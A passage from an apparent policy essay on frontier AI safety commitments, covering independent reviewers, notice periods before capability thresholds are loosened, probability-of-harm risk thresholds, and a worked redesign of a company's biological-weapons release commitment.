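The chief executive could still influence the choice of reviewer, cut the reviewer's budget or withhold awkward results. It would help if only the board could appoint or dismiss the reviewer, and if the reviewer received the raw test results directly. Someone with no ties to the company would be more independent but might not understand the evidence. The FDA similarly warns that defining independence too rigidly can exclude the people who know most about the subject from monitoring boards.

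### Notice before a threshold gets looser

All of these protections are weak if the company can amend them the week before a launch. California's SB 53 lets a company publish a change after making it. A notice period would require the company to publish the change before it takes effect, which would fix the terms that apply to a model before anyone knows how dangerous the model is.

The FDA's draft guidance offers a partial precedent. It asks companies to discuss unplanned changes to a trial with the agency first if the changes are based on interim data, but to act as quickly as possible if patients are in immediate danger. An AI company could likewise tighten a threshold immediately but wait before loosening one.

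The company could easily plan around a short wait by announcing the change a month before it expected to need it. It would be safer to apply a looser threshold only to models that start training after the notice period ends. The notice should also cover new interpretations, such as the one OpenAI relied on when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Thresholds stated as a probability of harm

A capability threshold is only a proxy for risk, so a company could instead state how much risk it will accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls such a limit a risk threshold. In American aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below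 1 in a million a year.

A numerical limit on risk is attractive mainly because risk is what the public cares about. It also lets a company apply the same standard to cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas with capability thresholds the company may accept very different levels of risk in the two areas without anyone noticing. Because the company chooses the limit before estimating the risk, it can't look at the estimate and then decide that this much risk is fine. It can also adopt better safeguards as they appear without changing the limit.

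The main objection is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know their models, and governments, which know more about potential attackers. Suppose a company will accept an added chance of 1 in 1,000 a year of a biological attack, and its safeguards fail to stop one attacker in 1,000. If 20 people a year seriously attempt an attack, the model can raise each person's chance of success by at most 5 percentage points without exceeding that threshold. If only 2 people try, the limit is 50 points, and if 200 try, it is half a point. Because the company can only guess how many people will try, the same risk threshold could permit a very dangerous model or forbid a nearly harmless one.

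This uncertainty also lets a company get round the limit by producing a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about separate steps of an attack: having the idea, acquiring the materials, growing the agent, preparing it and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step is less able to aim for a convenient total. But small biases would still compound. If a model raises the chance of success at each of five steps from 50 to 60 percent, the chance of completing all five rises from about 3 percent to 8 percent. If every assessor lowered their estimate from 60 to 54 percent, the combined estimate would fall from about 8 percent to less than 5.

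People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The acceptable risk of an accident that kills 1,000 people is 100,000 times higher in British rules on transporting dangerous substances than in Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels. Koessler and colleagues argue that AI companies already decide implicitly how much risk to accept whenever they release a model, so it would be better to discuss that decision openly. They also warn against measuring added risk from a baseline that includes competitors' expected models, since each company might then behave recklessly if it expected the others to.

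They recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and relying on the capability thresholds for decisions. An estimate above the risk threshold might require the company to run more tests, or to notify its board or a regulator, possibly with a right of veto. This seems right while the estimates are so poor. Even a rough calculation would require the company to publish its assumptions about attackers and safeguards, which outsiders could then dispute.

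### The biological weapons commitment, rewritten

In the opening section, an invented company had a fixed and a discretionary version of its promise to hold back a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. A version that combines the two might look like this:

| Part | The rewritten commitment |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The model raises a science graduate's chance of completing a set series of laboratory tasks by at least 15 percentage points, compared with using only a search engine |
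| Early warning | The model can explain what went wrong in most of a set of failed experiments chosen by outside biologists |
| Evidence | A trial with 60 graduates and a harmless organism, registered with its pass mark before training starts |
| Decision rule | After the early warning, the threshold counts as met until the trial shows with 95 percent confidence that the model's help is below 15 points |
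| Decision-maker | An outside laboratory reports the result. The company may always add safeguards, but may remove them against the result only if a reviewer whom the board alone can dismiss agrees and publishes the reasons |
| Consequence | No release until outside testers have attacked the safeguards for 500 hours without getting usable advice |
| Amendments | Stricter terms apply immediately. Looser terms need 90 days' notice and apply only to models that start training afterwards |

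The 15-point limit could come from a risk threshold. Under the previous example's assumptions, it would correspond to about seven serious attempts a year, if success at the laboratory tasks matched success with a real weapon.

The safeguards stay on if nine of the thirty graduates with the model finish the tasks, against four of the thirty without it. They also stay on if only seven with the model finish, although that result would have released the model under the original fixed trigger. The lead is then 10 points, but in such a small trial the true lead could plausibly be as high as 26. A tie at four each would only just clear the model, with an upper limit of about 14 points on the true lead.

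A model that gave no help would pass this test only about half the time with 60 graduates, but about four times in five with 130. A company that wants to drop the safeguards therefore has a reason to pay for a larger trial, whereas under the original fixed trigger a small, uninformative trial could work in its favour. The company can also skip the trial and release the model with the safeguards on, once they have survived the 500 hours.

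People still make important decisions. If the trial ends in a tie but the transcripts show the model solving the step where everyone else got stuck, the staff can keep the safeguards. If nine graduates succeed and the company learns that five of them had already worked in a virology laboratory, it can ask the reviewer to discount the result. The reviewer might agree, but would have to explain why in public.

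The reviewer could still be too friendly, and the laboratory tasks could be a poor guide to making a weapon. The 500-hour requirement might also prove impossible to meet. The grading rubric includes feasibility as a criterion because a company may depend on safeguards that it later finds it can't build. In that case this commitment would amount to a pause, and the company would be tempted to repeal it. It could, but only by announcing the change 90 days ahead, and the model that had caused the problem would remain under the old terms.
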